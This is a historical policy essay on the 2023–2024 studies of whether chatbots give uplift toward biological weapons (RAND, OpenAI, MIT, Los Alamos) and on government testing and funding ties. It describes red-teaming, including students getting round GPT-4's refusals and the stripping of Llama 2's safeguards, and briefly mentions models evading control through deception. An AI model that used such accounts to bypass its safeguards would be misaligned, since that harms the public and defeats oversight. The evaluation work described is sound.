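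The gap between experts and students is difficult to interpret. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The experts may have gained more because they knew more biology or because they had the less restricted model. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. OpenAI suggested that the improvement in completeness might partly reflect language models' tendency to give long answers, since people often don't write down every detail they find.

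In the first GPT-4 tests, experts reported that the model shortened research by several hours. When OpenAI later tested with a control group, it found no time savings. The new tasks took only 20 to 30 minutes each, so savings of several hours were impossible, but the earlier testers' impression of speed still probably deserves less weight than it received in 2023.

OpenAI gave several reasons why its conclusion was less reassuring than RAND's. It had tested more people, used different tasks and scoring, and given the experts a model that didn't refuse. It had also tested individuals, whereas RAND tested teams. Testing individuals may have made GPT-4's effect easier to see, since a knowledgeable teammate can make up for not having a model.

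### Who was behind the four studies

| | MIT class, June 2023 | Open-weights exercise, October 2023 | RAND exercise, January 2024 | OpenAI study, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it | Esvelt | Esvelt and three colleagues | RAND | OpenAI |
| Who paid | No funder named | Open Philanthropy | Individual donors not established | OpenAI, apparently |
| Who judged the answers | The groups reported their own findings | Esvelt's group | Eight judges, including two from RAND and two from Gryphon | Gryphon |
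| Who supplied the model | Anyone could use the chatbots | Meta published it; others removed the safeguards | Unnamed developers; both models had safeguards | OpenAI |

OpenAI divided the work in its study the same way Anthropic had in its project with Gryphon. Casagrande was one of the study's 13 authors. The study was also part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for detecting catastrophic risks from its models, so it belongs to the work that grew out of AI safety.

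The MIT class is the best evidence in this group that biosecurity specialists would have tested chatbots even without AI safety researchers. A biosecurity scientist thought of it, it cost almost nothing, and the models were publicly available. It was not fully independent, however, because Soice and colleagues were already familiar with AI companies' safety work and cited Anthropic's research on training a model to follow written principles. The open-weights exercise is weaker evidence. Open Philanthropy paid for it, and Gopal and colleagues framed it partly in AI safety terms, asking what would happen if future systems were "aligned with human well-being" but anyone could retrain them.

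It is harder to say whether RAND acted independently. It had received Open Philanthropy money in 2023, and its president, Jason Matheny, had once worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Mouton and colleagues took their methods from social science and military planning, and defended the study of terrible possibilities by pointing to Herman Kahn, who analyzed nuclear war in the 1950s and 1960s. As sources of the concerns they examined, they cited the MIT class and the Spiez experiment, but also Dario Amodei's Senate testimony and a public statement on AI risk by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. RAND therefore used its own method, but it chose the subject at least partly because of a debate that AI companies and AI safety researchers had helped to start.

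### The objection from tacit knowledge

All four studies measured information, and some scholars of biological weapons thought that was the wrong thing to measure. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied the Soviet and American weapons programs among others, had argued in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that the main obstacles were tacit knowledge and the difficulty of organizing people to pass it on. Soviet specialists who moved weapons work to a new plant in Kazakhstan, for example, had to bring experienced staff as well as the written procedures. Kathleen Vogel had earlier reached a similar view from her study of the synthetic poliovirus. Also in 2014, Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris challenged what they called myths about synthetic biology, including the belief that it was making biology easy for untrained people.

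According to this argument, a chatbot can pass on only what somebody has written down, because its language model learns from text. A chatbot that explains the written part better would therefore leave the main obstacle in place.

OpenAI's results gave this argument some support. The company was surprised that a quick internet search often turned up detailed dangerous procedures and troubleshooting advice. Because bioterrorism is still rare, it reasoned that the bottleneck is more likely to be access to a laboratory or expertise in fields such as virology. Mouton and colleagues made a similar point using historical data. Of roughly 210,000 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years, only 36 used a biological weapon, and the median number of deaths in those attacks was zero. Neither observation proves that skill is the obstacle, because most terrorists may never have wanted a biological weapon.

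Those who worry about chatbots dispute the inference that a chatbot can't help with skills learned by practice. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, points out that some attackers have lacked ordinary knowledge. One proposed explanation for the failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological program is that its lead scientist, a trained virologist, did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. A chatbot can mention that difference unprompted, while a textbook reader has to think to look it up. Sandbrink also called it an open question whether the models of 2023 taught such subjects better than a search engine, so the argument was about what models might do. RAND's and OpenAI's experiments were early attempts to find out.

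Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, go further and argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. Their main case is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also consider past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. The bomb case shows that a determined person can acquire more practical skill than experts might expect. But making explosives doesn't require keeping organisms alive, and the case is one success chosen from an unknown number of attempts. Project Bacchus is a closer precedent, because its team had to grow living bacteria.

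The disagreement is about whether advice can replace practice. A beginner who describes a failed experiment to a chatbot and gets a useful suggestion has received some of the help an experienced colleague would have offered. If such advice works often enough, the need for tacit knowledge becomes a weaker barrier, even though the model has no hands-on experience. Settling the question requires a laboratory experiment with a control group rather than scores for written plans, and nobody published a large experiment of this kind until 2026.

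### The objection about weak citations

In November 2023, between RAND's interim report and its results, the blogger 1a3orn raised a different objection to the evidence in his post *Propaganda or Science*. He traced the citations in policy papers that recommended restricting open-weights models partly because of bioterrorism. He found that the papers relied on a handful of sources, which did not show that a language model gave an attacker more than the internet or a textbook would. The MIT studies were clearly open to this objection, since neither had a comparison group without a model.

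Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that they had never claimed chatbots provide information nobody could get elsewhere. People use chatbots for things they could look up because it is easier, and ease affects what people do. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks a fact on the internet is automatically harmless, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the experiment. Showing that chatbots make a task easier requires a comparison group just as much as showing that they provide new information does.

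RAND and OpenAI supplied that comparison within three months of the post, though both had planned their studies before he wrote it. The results largely support his view of the evidence available at the time. In 2023 nobody had publicly shown that a language model helped people plan a biological attack better than the internet did. That doesn't settle whether the danger was real or would grow. A policy that takes years to put in place can reasonably rest on a forecast, as long as its proponents present the forecast as a forecast.

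### Would biosecurity specialists have given chatbots priority?

The objections from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Vogel and Lentzos suggest that an important part of the biosecurity community would not have made chatbots a top priority. They had argued for years that analysts overrated new technology and underrated skill and organization. Someone who held that view in 2022 and had money for one project would more likely have studied how laboratory skills spread, or how weapons programs fail, than paid experts to question GPT-4.

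But the scholars were criticizing other people in their own field. An intelligence agency with the habits Vogel complained of would have been quick to worry about an AI model that explains biology to anyone who asks. The objections are therefore evidence that academics who study weapons programs were skeptical of the danger, and perhaps also that the officials they criticized were inclined to worry about it. Esvelt and Casagrande, who both worked on biosecurity, were alarmed by what they saw.

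The objection is also compatible with testing. A skeptic who expects chatbots to fail in the laboratory might welcome an experiment, since it could confirm that prediction. Lentzos herself had co-written the article on the Spiez experiment, although that experiment did not involve a chatbot.

Treating chatbots as a low priority would probably have affected the size of the tests more than whether anyone ran them. Esvelt's class at MIT needed about ten people for an hour. RAND's exercise involved 45 people for up to 80 hours each, or as many as 3,600 hours of work before judging began, and OpenAI had to pay for 100 vetted participants, special software and a secure site. An institution doesn't spend that much on a question it considers minor. If nobody had made chatbots a priority, there would likely have been more demonstrations like the one at MIT by early 2024, but few or no controlled comparisons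 to show whether any alarm they raised was justified.

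## 2023–2024: Governments and national laboratories take up testing

Until July 2023, AI companies tested language models for biological misuse only if they chose to. Over the next year and a half, the American and British governments got developers to promise such tests, ordered some companies to report the results, and began testing models themselves. Biodefense offices and national laboratories did much of the American work, usually because the White House had assigned it to them. The main exception in the public record is an unidentified government client of Gryphon Scientific.

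### The July 2023 commitments

On July 21, 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the promises listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first was to have employees and outsiders red-team their models for misuse, harm to society and threats to national security. For every major release, they would consult independent experts and pay significant attention to whether the model made it easier to develop, design, acquire or use a biological, chemical or radiological weapon. They would also publish their safety evaluations, leaving out anything it would be irresponsible to disclose.

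These promises applied only to future models more powerful than any on the market, so companies did not have to test GPT-4 or Claude 2. They were also voluntary. When more companies joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) asked them to examine each risk only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", so a company with a narrow product could reasonably skip biological testing.

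The idea for the biological tests probably came from the companies' existing practice. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) notes that many AI companies were already red teaming, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had included biology. The list of risks also covered a model's ability to copy itself, which the Alignment Research Center had tested in GPT-4 but which was not a traditional concern of biodefense. White House officials may have had their own reasons for including biology. Rocco Casagrande, Gryphon's founder, took a box of test tubes to a White House briefing in the spring or summer of 2023. If the briefing came before the commitments, it could have made officials more interested in a promise that the companies were already prepared to make.

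### What Executive Order 14110 assigned

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023, and his successor revoked it in January 2025. RAND staff helped draft it. The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its first example is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other two are models that enable powerful cyberattacks and models that escape human control through deception. A model with safeguards still counts, which makes sense because other people may be able to remove them, as developers had done with Llama 2.

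The order assigned work on AI and biology to several departments. It set each deadline in days, which the table converts into dates.

| Department | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Make developers of the largest models report their red-teaming results, including any on biological weapons | January 28, 2024 |
| Defense | Hire the National Academies to study how AI could increase or reduce biological risks | February 27, 2024 |
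| Homeland Security | Evaluate how people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and report to the president | April 27, 2024 |
| Energy | Plan, and build as far as money allowed, tools and facilities for testing whether AI models can produce biological, chemical, nuclear and other hazards | July 26, 2024 |
| Commerce, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Write guidelines for red teaming and begin work on benchmarks, including for biosecurity | July 26, 2024 |

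Until NIST finished its guidelines, companies had to report the results of "any" model tests they had run relating to biological weapons, but the reporting rule did not itself require them to run any. The Energy Department's task went further, because it would give the government tools to examine models itself. The department had to prepare for both what AI systems could already do and what they might soon be able to do. Gryphon and Anthropic had likewise tried to measure how fast Claude was improving.

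Developers had to report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (basic computer calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order also covered computing clusters that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold in nearly 12 days and the biological one in about 17 minutes.

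Biological models can be much smaller than chatbots and still be powerful in their one subject, so a single threshold would have missed nearly all of them. But computing power is a crude measure of danger, because it doesn't show whether the training data included dangerous viruses. A chatbot trained on every biology textbook would also still be subject to the higher threshold, because most of its training data would be ordinary text.

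The order also required agencies that fund life science to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. It directed Homeland Security to develop a way of stress-testing the screening, 17 years after *The Guardian* had done so with a fragment of smallpox DNA. In *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology welcomed the purchasing requirement, which it said experts had recommended for nearly two decades, but noted that it would not affect a lone attacker without federal funding. Influence between the AI and biosecurity communities therefore ran both ways. Concern about AI gave biosecurity specialists an opportunity to get an old proposal adopted, and someone who helped draft the order knew of that proposal.

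Departments usually comment on an executive order before the president signs it, and an office that wants a task can ask the White House for it, so a task assigned by the president may have begun as a biodefense official's idea. But the public record doesn't show any of these departments asking for a test of a language model before the order.

Once NIST had its task, it asked the public for advice, and Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) replied for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio in *Request for Information by NIST on its E.O. 14110 Responsibilities*. They recommended benchmarks, open-ended questions marked by another AI model, and practical tasks. They wanted evaluators to test each model twice before release, once with its safeguards and once after retraining had removed them. Citing the RAND and OpenAI experiments, they accepted that current models did not seem to increase biological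 risk significantly, but they wanted tests that could track improvement. SecureBio had expanded its technical team because of AI's progress over the previous year. By February 2024, at least one biosecurity group had a detailed plan for government testing, although Esvelt's group had also received Open Philanthropy money for its open-weights exercise.

### The Homeland Security report

The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the report the order required. The office consulted the Energy Department, AI companies, academics, independent evaluators of AI models, and experts on AI and on weapons of mass destruction. It finished the 24-page report in late April 2024 and published it in June, according to MeriTalk.

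The DHS office concluded that AI could make it easier for attackers to conceive and carry out chemical and biological attacks. Needing a laboratory was still an obstacle, but the office warned that attackers might get around it, possibly anonymously, by using "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers. It also acknowledged that some chemical and biological models often failed or produced made-up results, as Axios' *DHS* (2024) reports.

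The DHS report's recommendations were not binding, and many concerned data and access. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) lists recommendations for guidance on keeping sensitive biological and chemical data out of public training sets, closer oversight of cloud labs, and rules for releasing biological design tools. The report also recommended legal protection for people who report a vulnerability. It proposed a standard testing framework under which outside evaluators would red-team models before release and developers would report hazards afterwards.

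Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, called the report a "task from the president" in an interview with Nover, *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*. The Department of Homeland Security (2024) also presented the report as a response to the order, although its secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, said the order had sped up AI work already under way across the department.

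The department arguably needed no order to write such a report, because since 2004 it had been required to assess new biological threats every two years and could have included chatbots. It may have done so in secret. But a spokesperson told Nextgov in June 2024 that the office "will integrate AI analysis into established threat and risk assessments", which suggests that AI had previously played little part in them. For this office at least, that duty does not seem to have been enough to produce an early assessment of chatbots.

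Callahan also told Nover that studying AI more closely had made her "more sanguine". She said the technology was at an early stage, developers were keen to cooperate, and making a weapon was still physically hard. She thought it was the right time to set standards but wasn't asking for new regulatory powers. An office with that view would probably have supported some testing without treating it as urgent. Neither her interview nor the department's announcement mentions the office testing a model itself.

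### BENGAL, an intelligence program for testing language models

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began planning a program on the dangers of language models before the executive order. IARPA gave notice of the program on August 25, 2023, according to Nextgov's *IARPA teases event for large language model vulnerability mitigation tools* (2023). It released a draft call for proposals, *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), on October 20, ten days before the order. In the draft, IARPA justified the program by the needs of the intelligence agencies and cited no instruction from the president.

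Those agencies wanted to use language models to summarize large amounts of information, but they worried that the models would mislead analysts or leak secrets. IARPA therefore asked for software that would check a model for such faults, much as a virus scanner checks a computer. It had four topics:

- biased answers, and ways to show analysts other perspectives;
- false statements that a model presents as fact;
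- leaks of sensitive information;
- unreliable or deliberately corrupted sources.

None of them concerned biology, though one possible project on leaks resembled a biosecurity problem. It would estimate, from a series of individually harmless questions, how likely the user was to be seeking a particular secret. The same method might detect someone piecing together instructions for a weapon, but IARPA was concerned with classified information.

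IARPA's *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models' Stripes* (2023) says the program grew out of the government's interest in using language models safely, and that the government also wanted to identify and reduce malicious use. The program appears to be independent of AI safety, since intelligence officials designed it to meet their own needs, with government money. Jason Matheny, who had once worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018, but he left five years before BENGAL. The program is therefore good evidence that a security agency would have tested language models without AI safety researchers. It also suggests that such an agency would have started with the faults that affected its own staff. IARPA left out biological threats, although it was familiar with them, having funded software for screening DNA sequences in the late 2010s.

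The program was also slow. *BENGAL Program Overview* (McKinnon, 2023) listed funding of up to $4 million per team over two years, with work expected to begin in the summer of 2024. IARPA's *BENGAL* now gives a start date of 2026. AI companies released several generations of models in between. A biological testing program with similar delays might have missed every model it was designed to examine, even with excellent staff.

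### Gryphon's pitch and its unnamed government client

Gryphon Scientific sought partners for a team at an IARPA event for potential bidders on October 24, 2023. *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk* (Rush, 2023) described the firm's work on language models and biology. Gryphon was writing question sets to measure models' knowledge of biology and biological warfare, and to predict the knowledge of later models. It was also working with others on a live test of how much models helped adversaries with different backgrounds, and was developing "Red Lines", levels of ability at which a model's risk of enabling misuse would probably outweigh its benefits to science and society.

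Gryphon's offer fit the program's general interest in malicious use better than it fit any of the program's four topics. IARPA now lists Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, the University of Pennsylvania, the University of Southern California and IBM as the five lead organizations. Gryphon is not among them, though a biological proposal was unlikely to win easily in a competition about the reliability of intelligence analysis.

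The pitch lists "leading LLM developers", the US government and the government of an unspecified G7 country as clients for its biological work. Some part of the US government was therefore involved in biological misuse testing at least six days before Biden signed the order.

Rush's mention of "partnering" with government entities could be the best evidence that a government office took up testing on its own initiative, but too much is unknown. She did not identify the agency or say when its involvement began, how much it paid or who approached whom. She was also advertising, and "partnering" can mean anything from a large contract to occasional meetings. Even if a biodefense office hired Gryphon in the summer of 2023 without White House prompting, it could have got the idea from the results of the firm's work for Anthropic, which had begun in February.

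### OpenAI and Los Alamos

On July 10, 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a joint experiment on whether an AI model could help people do laboratory work. Los Alamos, the Energy Department laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs, also does biological research. OpenAI (2024) said that both trained scientists and novices would attempt harmless, standard tasks with help from its model GPT-4o. The tasks would stand in for more complicated work that someone could misuse. The researchers planned to measure how much the model improved participants' accuracy and the share of tasks they completed.

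The plan addressed the main objection to the experiments of 2023 and early 2024, that they had tested only written work. GPT-4o could also accept images and speech, so a novice could point a camera at the equipment and ask what had gone wrong. This made the planned experiments a better test of whether a model can make up for missing tacit knowledge. OpenAI also planned to include unreleased voice features, which the laboratory could not have tested without the company.

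Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos said who proposed their experiment. Both connected it to the executive order, and they announced it 16 days before the Energy Department's deadline for a testing plan. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) said the work would follow OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the company's policy on catastrophic risk influenced what the laboratory would measure. But the laboratory had also set up its own group on AI risks and threats. Nick Generous, a deputy group leader at the laboratory, told Axios that he wanted to identify and reduce any risks before they became a problem (*OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab*, 2024).

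Los Alamos also described the earlier evidence more confidently than OpenAI had. The laboratory's announcement cited a finding that GPT-4 "provided a mild uplift", whereas OpenAI had reported "at most a mild uplift".

Generous and three other researchers published a pilot study in December 2025, 17 months after the announcement. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a small protein, with or without help from an AI model. The study used a reasoning model, a newer type that works through a problem before it answers, rather than GPT-4o. All the participants were novices, although OpenAI had planned to include experts too.

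Los Alamos National Laboratory describes what is almost certainly the same study, in which non-experts learned with AI guidance to make bacteria produce insulin. The laboratory says the findings show ways AI can raise novices' skills, for both good and harmful purposes. That is a cautious claim about what is possible, and a pilot is a weak basis for estimating the size of the effect. People who work at a national laboratory are also probably more comfortable with technical work than most beginners, even if they have never done an experiment.

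The design nevertheless improved on Project Bacchus by including a control group, which had only internet access. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, argues that most discussion of AI and biology still treats uplift as a benchmark score and so misses what matters in practice.

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, OpenAI provided the models and explained how they worked, while the laboratory provided the scientific expertise and designed the experiment. The laboratory paid for the work from a fund for research of its own choosing, which is some evidence that its scientists wanted to do it and were not just carrying out an order. But they started after the order had made AI testing an official task of their department, so it is unclear whether they would have chosen the same project a year earlier.

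### Why nuclear testing needed the government

The Energy Department was in a much stronger position to test AI models for nuclear risks. Its National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the American nuclear arsenal, and in April 2024 the agency's specialists began testing in a classified setting whether Claude would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic disclosed the project that November.

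Anthropic could not have done this work alone. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen or a computer produces it. A company without security clearances can't write a proper set of test questions, because the correct answers are secret, and its staff would have no lawful way to check whether its model's answers were right.

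In nuclear testing, the government controlled the expertise and Anthropic controlled the model, so each needed the other. But most of the biology that would matter to an attacker is in published journals, and many of the people who understand it work at universities and private firms. Anthropic could hire Gryphon for 150 hours and had little need to wait for a government office. This helps explain why biodefense offices played such a small part in the first biological tests, even if they were just as worried as their nuclear colleagues.

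The difference also affected the Homeland Security report. Callahan told Nover that her office focused on chemical and biological threats partly because the Energy Department was preparing a separate, classified report on radiological and nuclear ones, and partly because AI was further along in chemistry and biology.

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that its project with the nuclear agency had also produced a safeguard: a classifier, or program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. It was right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests. The agency had supplied a list of warning signs that it could share without revealing secrets. A biodefense agency could do something similar with intelligence about what terrorists have tried, information that Gryphon's biologists would not normally have.

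Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI shows that government plans for chemical and biological testing were still far behind those for nuclear testing. It directed the National Nuclear Security Administration to develop the ability to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. For chemical and biological weapons, it called for a roadmap toward future classified tests, to be developed by the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the new US AI Safety Institute.

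### The British taskforce and the safety institutes

Britain gave the job to a new taskforce on AI models, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. In June it appointed as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had published an essay in the *Financial Times* two months earlier calling for a slower race toward "God-like AI". Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the same month that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research, a kind of access that no biodefense laboratory is known to have obtained for itself.

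Security officials advised the taskforce from early on. Its advisory board, announced in September 2023, included Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and a deputy national security adviser. It also included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had begun warning of catastrophic risk, and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center. The taskforce named the misuse of AI in biology and cyberattacks among its main concerns. Defense and intelligence agencies could advise it on those threats, but its purpose and its chair's stated views place it mainly in the AI safety community.

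The taskforce became the UK AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In May 2024 it published results for five unnamed models on more than 600 expert-written questions in chemistry and biology. Several models scored about as well as people with doctoral-level training. The benchmark tested only the models' own answers, so it did not measure uplift, the added ability a person gains from using a model.

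The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute, within NIST, as part of the same wave of policy. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before release. That November, the American and British institutes published the results of joint tests they had run on a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Biology was one of the four subjects tested. Government scientists could now examine an unreleased model, which no biodefense agency is publicly known to have done when OpenAI was testing GPT-4 in 2022. They gained that access through institutes created for AI safety, and only because the companies agreed.

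## Shared staff and funding, and the dispute over them since 2023

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* appeared in October 2023, about two weeks before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It described how Open Philanthropy's money had spread through congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and started a dispute that was still going on in 2026. Open Philanthropy also funds biosecurity research, and some of the people Politico named had worked on biological weapons before they worked on AI policy. Studies by groups such as RAND are poor evidence of what biosecurity specialists would have done on their own if AI safety money created the biosecurity community's interest in AI. They are better evidence if the same people had always worried about both biological threats and AI, although it is then harder to say who counts as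 a biosecurity specialist.

### From biological weapons to AI policy

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, has worked for most of the kinds of institution involved. RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), a profile from the summer he took over, traces his interest in biological weapons to his time on an HIV prevention project in India, when he heard that scientists had built a poliovirus in the 2002 Stony Brook experiment. Some of his colleagues had spent decades eradicating smallpox, and he expected that someone would eventually be able to rebuild that virus too. He read what he could about the risks of biotechnology and wrote to Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and had warned about those risks early. Marshall invited him to Washington.

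U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) lists Oxford University and the Center for Biosecurity, the forerunner of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, among Matheny's later employers. In 2007 he published a journal article on reducing the risk of human extinction. He then joined IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, to work on better ways of detecting biological weapons, and directed it from 2015 to 2018. He founded the Georgetown think tank CSET in 2019, led White House policy on technology and national security from March 2021 to June 2022, and moved to RAND in July 2022.

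Matheny's work on biological weapons began before Open Philanthropy existed, and his first job that depended on its money was at CSET. An employer's profile of its new chief tends to make a career look more purposeful than it was, but Matheny's early jobs are on record.

In September 2023 Matheny also became a trustee of Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company who can choose part of its board, and eventually a majority. He left that December. Anthropic said he wanted to avoid possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, according to a statement quoted by a reader in the comments on Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). He was a trustee when RAND published the interim report on its planning exercise and when its researchers advised the White House on the executive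 order. This doesn't show that Anthropic influenced either one, since the trustees oversee the company and not the other way round. But RAND's president did have a formal role at an AI company while RAND was testing language models and helping to write rules for them.

Jeff Alstott took a similar route. Aspen Security Forum's *Jeff Alstott* says that as a program manager at IARPA he covered AI, biosecurity, methods of analysis and the forecasting of science and technology. SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025), a conference biography, adds posts at the National Security Council and the White House science office before he became founding director of RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. He isn't a biologist and wrote his doctorate on complex networks, but he has named the return of smallpox as one of the risks that keep him awake. The government was paying him to work on AI and biosecurity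 well before ChatGPT was released, but neither biography shows that he combined the two in that work by studying how AI could help someone make a weapon.

In Britain, the biosecurity and AI-risk communities were connected largely through Oxford. Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on assessing AI and biotechnology together, did her biosecurity research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before moving to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that also works on AI. Jonas Sandbrink was a biosecurity researcher at Oxford when he wrote *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* in 2023, and later joined the British government's AI Safety Institute. Both started in biology, but learned to think about catastrophic biological risk at a university where many leading thinkers on AI risk also worked.

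Steph Guerra's career shows that a biosecurity specialist could reach AI testing through government work alone. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), she says that she had a doctorate in cancer research and was about six months into her first federal job when the Covid-19 pandemic began, which led her to switch to biosecurity. She worked at the White House science office and then at NIST, where she built up the government's capacity to evaluate AI models for national-security risks, before joining RAND. She gives no sign that AI safety groups influenced her choices, although the NIST job existed because the government had taken up AI safety.

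Sella Nevo moved from AI to biosecurity. According to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), he led a team at Google that used machine learning for humanitarian problems such as flood forecasting. At RAND he first ran the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats and emerging technology. In December 2023, VentureBeat asked him about his ties to effective altruism, the movement that supplied many of AI safety's early members. He replied that it had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone who had been in the field for long had probably come across it.

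That fairly answers the suggestion that knowing effective altruists is suspicious in itself. It doesn't settle how much the money mattered, because VentureBeat also reports that donors including Open Philanthropy funded Nevo's center. He now directs a larger center, which RAND's *Center on AI, Security, and Technology* describes as the successor to both the Meselson Center and the Technology and Security Policy Center. Donors support much of its research, and it runs a project on AI risk evaluation and biosecurity with the nonprofit METR. Biologists and AI specialists at RAND now share a director and a budget, so RAND's latest studies can't easily be credited to either community alone.

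People also moved between AI companies and the national-security world. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher whose nonprofit had tested GPT-4, left Anthropic's trust in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The trust later appointed Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security. According to Anthropic, he had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon.

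### Specialists without these ties

Rocco Casagrande, the best-known biodefense specialist in the history of these tests, is hard to classify as either independent of AI safety or part of it. He trained and began his career in biodefense, and his expertise was independent of AI safety. But by 2020 he had worked with researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Gryphon's known work on language models began with Anthropic, so his opportunity to apply that expertise to a language model was tied to AI safety.

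Others have no known connection with AI safety groups or donors. They include Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, Nick Generous of Los Alamos, and the academics Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley.

None of the four is known to have started a test of a language model before the AI companies did. The Spiez experiment, which Invernizzi helped write up, was about chemistry, and the Los Alamos project came two years after OpenAI began recruiting testers. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had argued that a lack of written information was not the main obstacle to making a weapon. So the specialists whose independence is easiest to establish provide little direct evidence that people in biodefense would have tested chatbots early. But four people are a small sample, and it would not include anyone who worked on the subject in secret.

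### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The table lists some of its larger grants to organizations mentioned in the dispute. It separates those made before 2022, the year OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4, from later ones.

| Recipient | Year | Amount | Given for |
|---|---|---|---|
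| **Before 2022** | | | |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | 2017 | $16 million | Biosecurity |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | AI safety |
| CSET | 2019 | $55 million | Security and emerging technology, chiefly AI |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | 2019 | $19.5 million | Biosecurity |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Security and emerging technology, chiefly AI |
| **2022 and later** | | | |
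| Horizon Institute for Public Service | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | Fellowships in technology policy, including AI and biosecurity |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | $5.2 million | AI safety |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | AI |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| RAND | 2024 | $2.5 million | AI |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6 million | AI |
| RAND | September 2025 | $10 million | AI evaluation and testing |

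The RAND figures for 2023 come from Politico, and the 2025 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026), a grant database entry. The five RAND gifts total $34 million, including $10 million for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy has also funded biosecurity work at the Nuclear Threat Initiative and SecureBio, as well as the MIT group's exercise with Llama 2.

The earlier biosecurity grants can't have been meant to encourage interest in chatbots, because no chatbot of the time could have helped anyone with biology. The Johns Hopkins center, which D. A. Henderson founded in 1998 after leading the eradication of smallpox, was also much older than its donor, Open Philanthropy. The grants may still have had an indirect effect, because Open Philanthropy wanted work on pandemics that could threaten civilization. A center that spends years on worst cases will probably take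 a new worst case more seriously than one that spends them on hospital preparedness.

The headings "AI" and "biosecurity" are of limited use for sorting the later grants, since a test of whether a chatbot helps with a biological weapon could come under either. Open Philanthropy classed its $2.5 million gift as work on risks from advanced AI, but on paper it let Matheny, a former biodefense researcher, decide how RAND would spend the money. He chose a training program in technology policy and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. According to Open Philanthropy, he allocated the $6 million to the Technology and Security Policy Center.

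In an interview with Schneider, *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, Matheny said of the sponsors who pay for a study that "they own the question. We own the results." RAND tries to persuade sponsors to ask better questions, and he thought it succeeded perhaps a third of the time. He also said that foundation money gave RAND more freedom than government contracts did.

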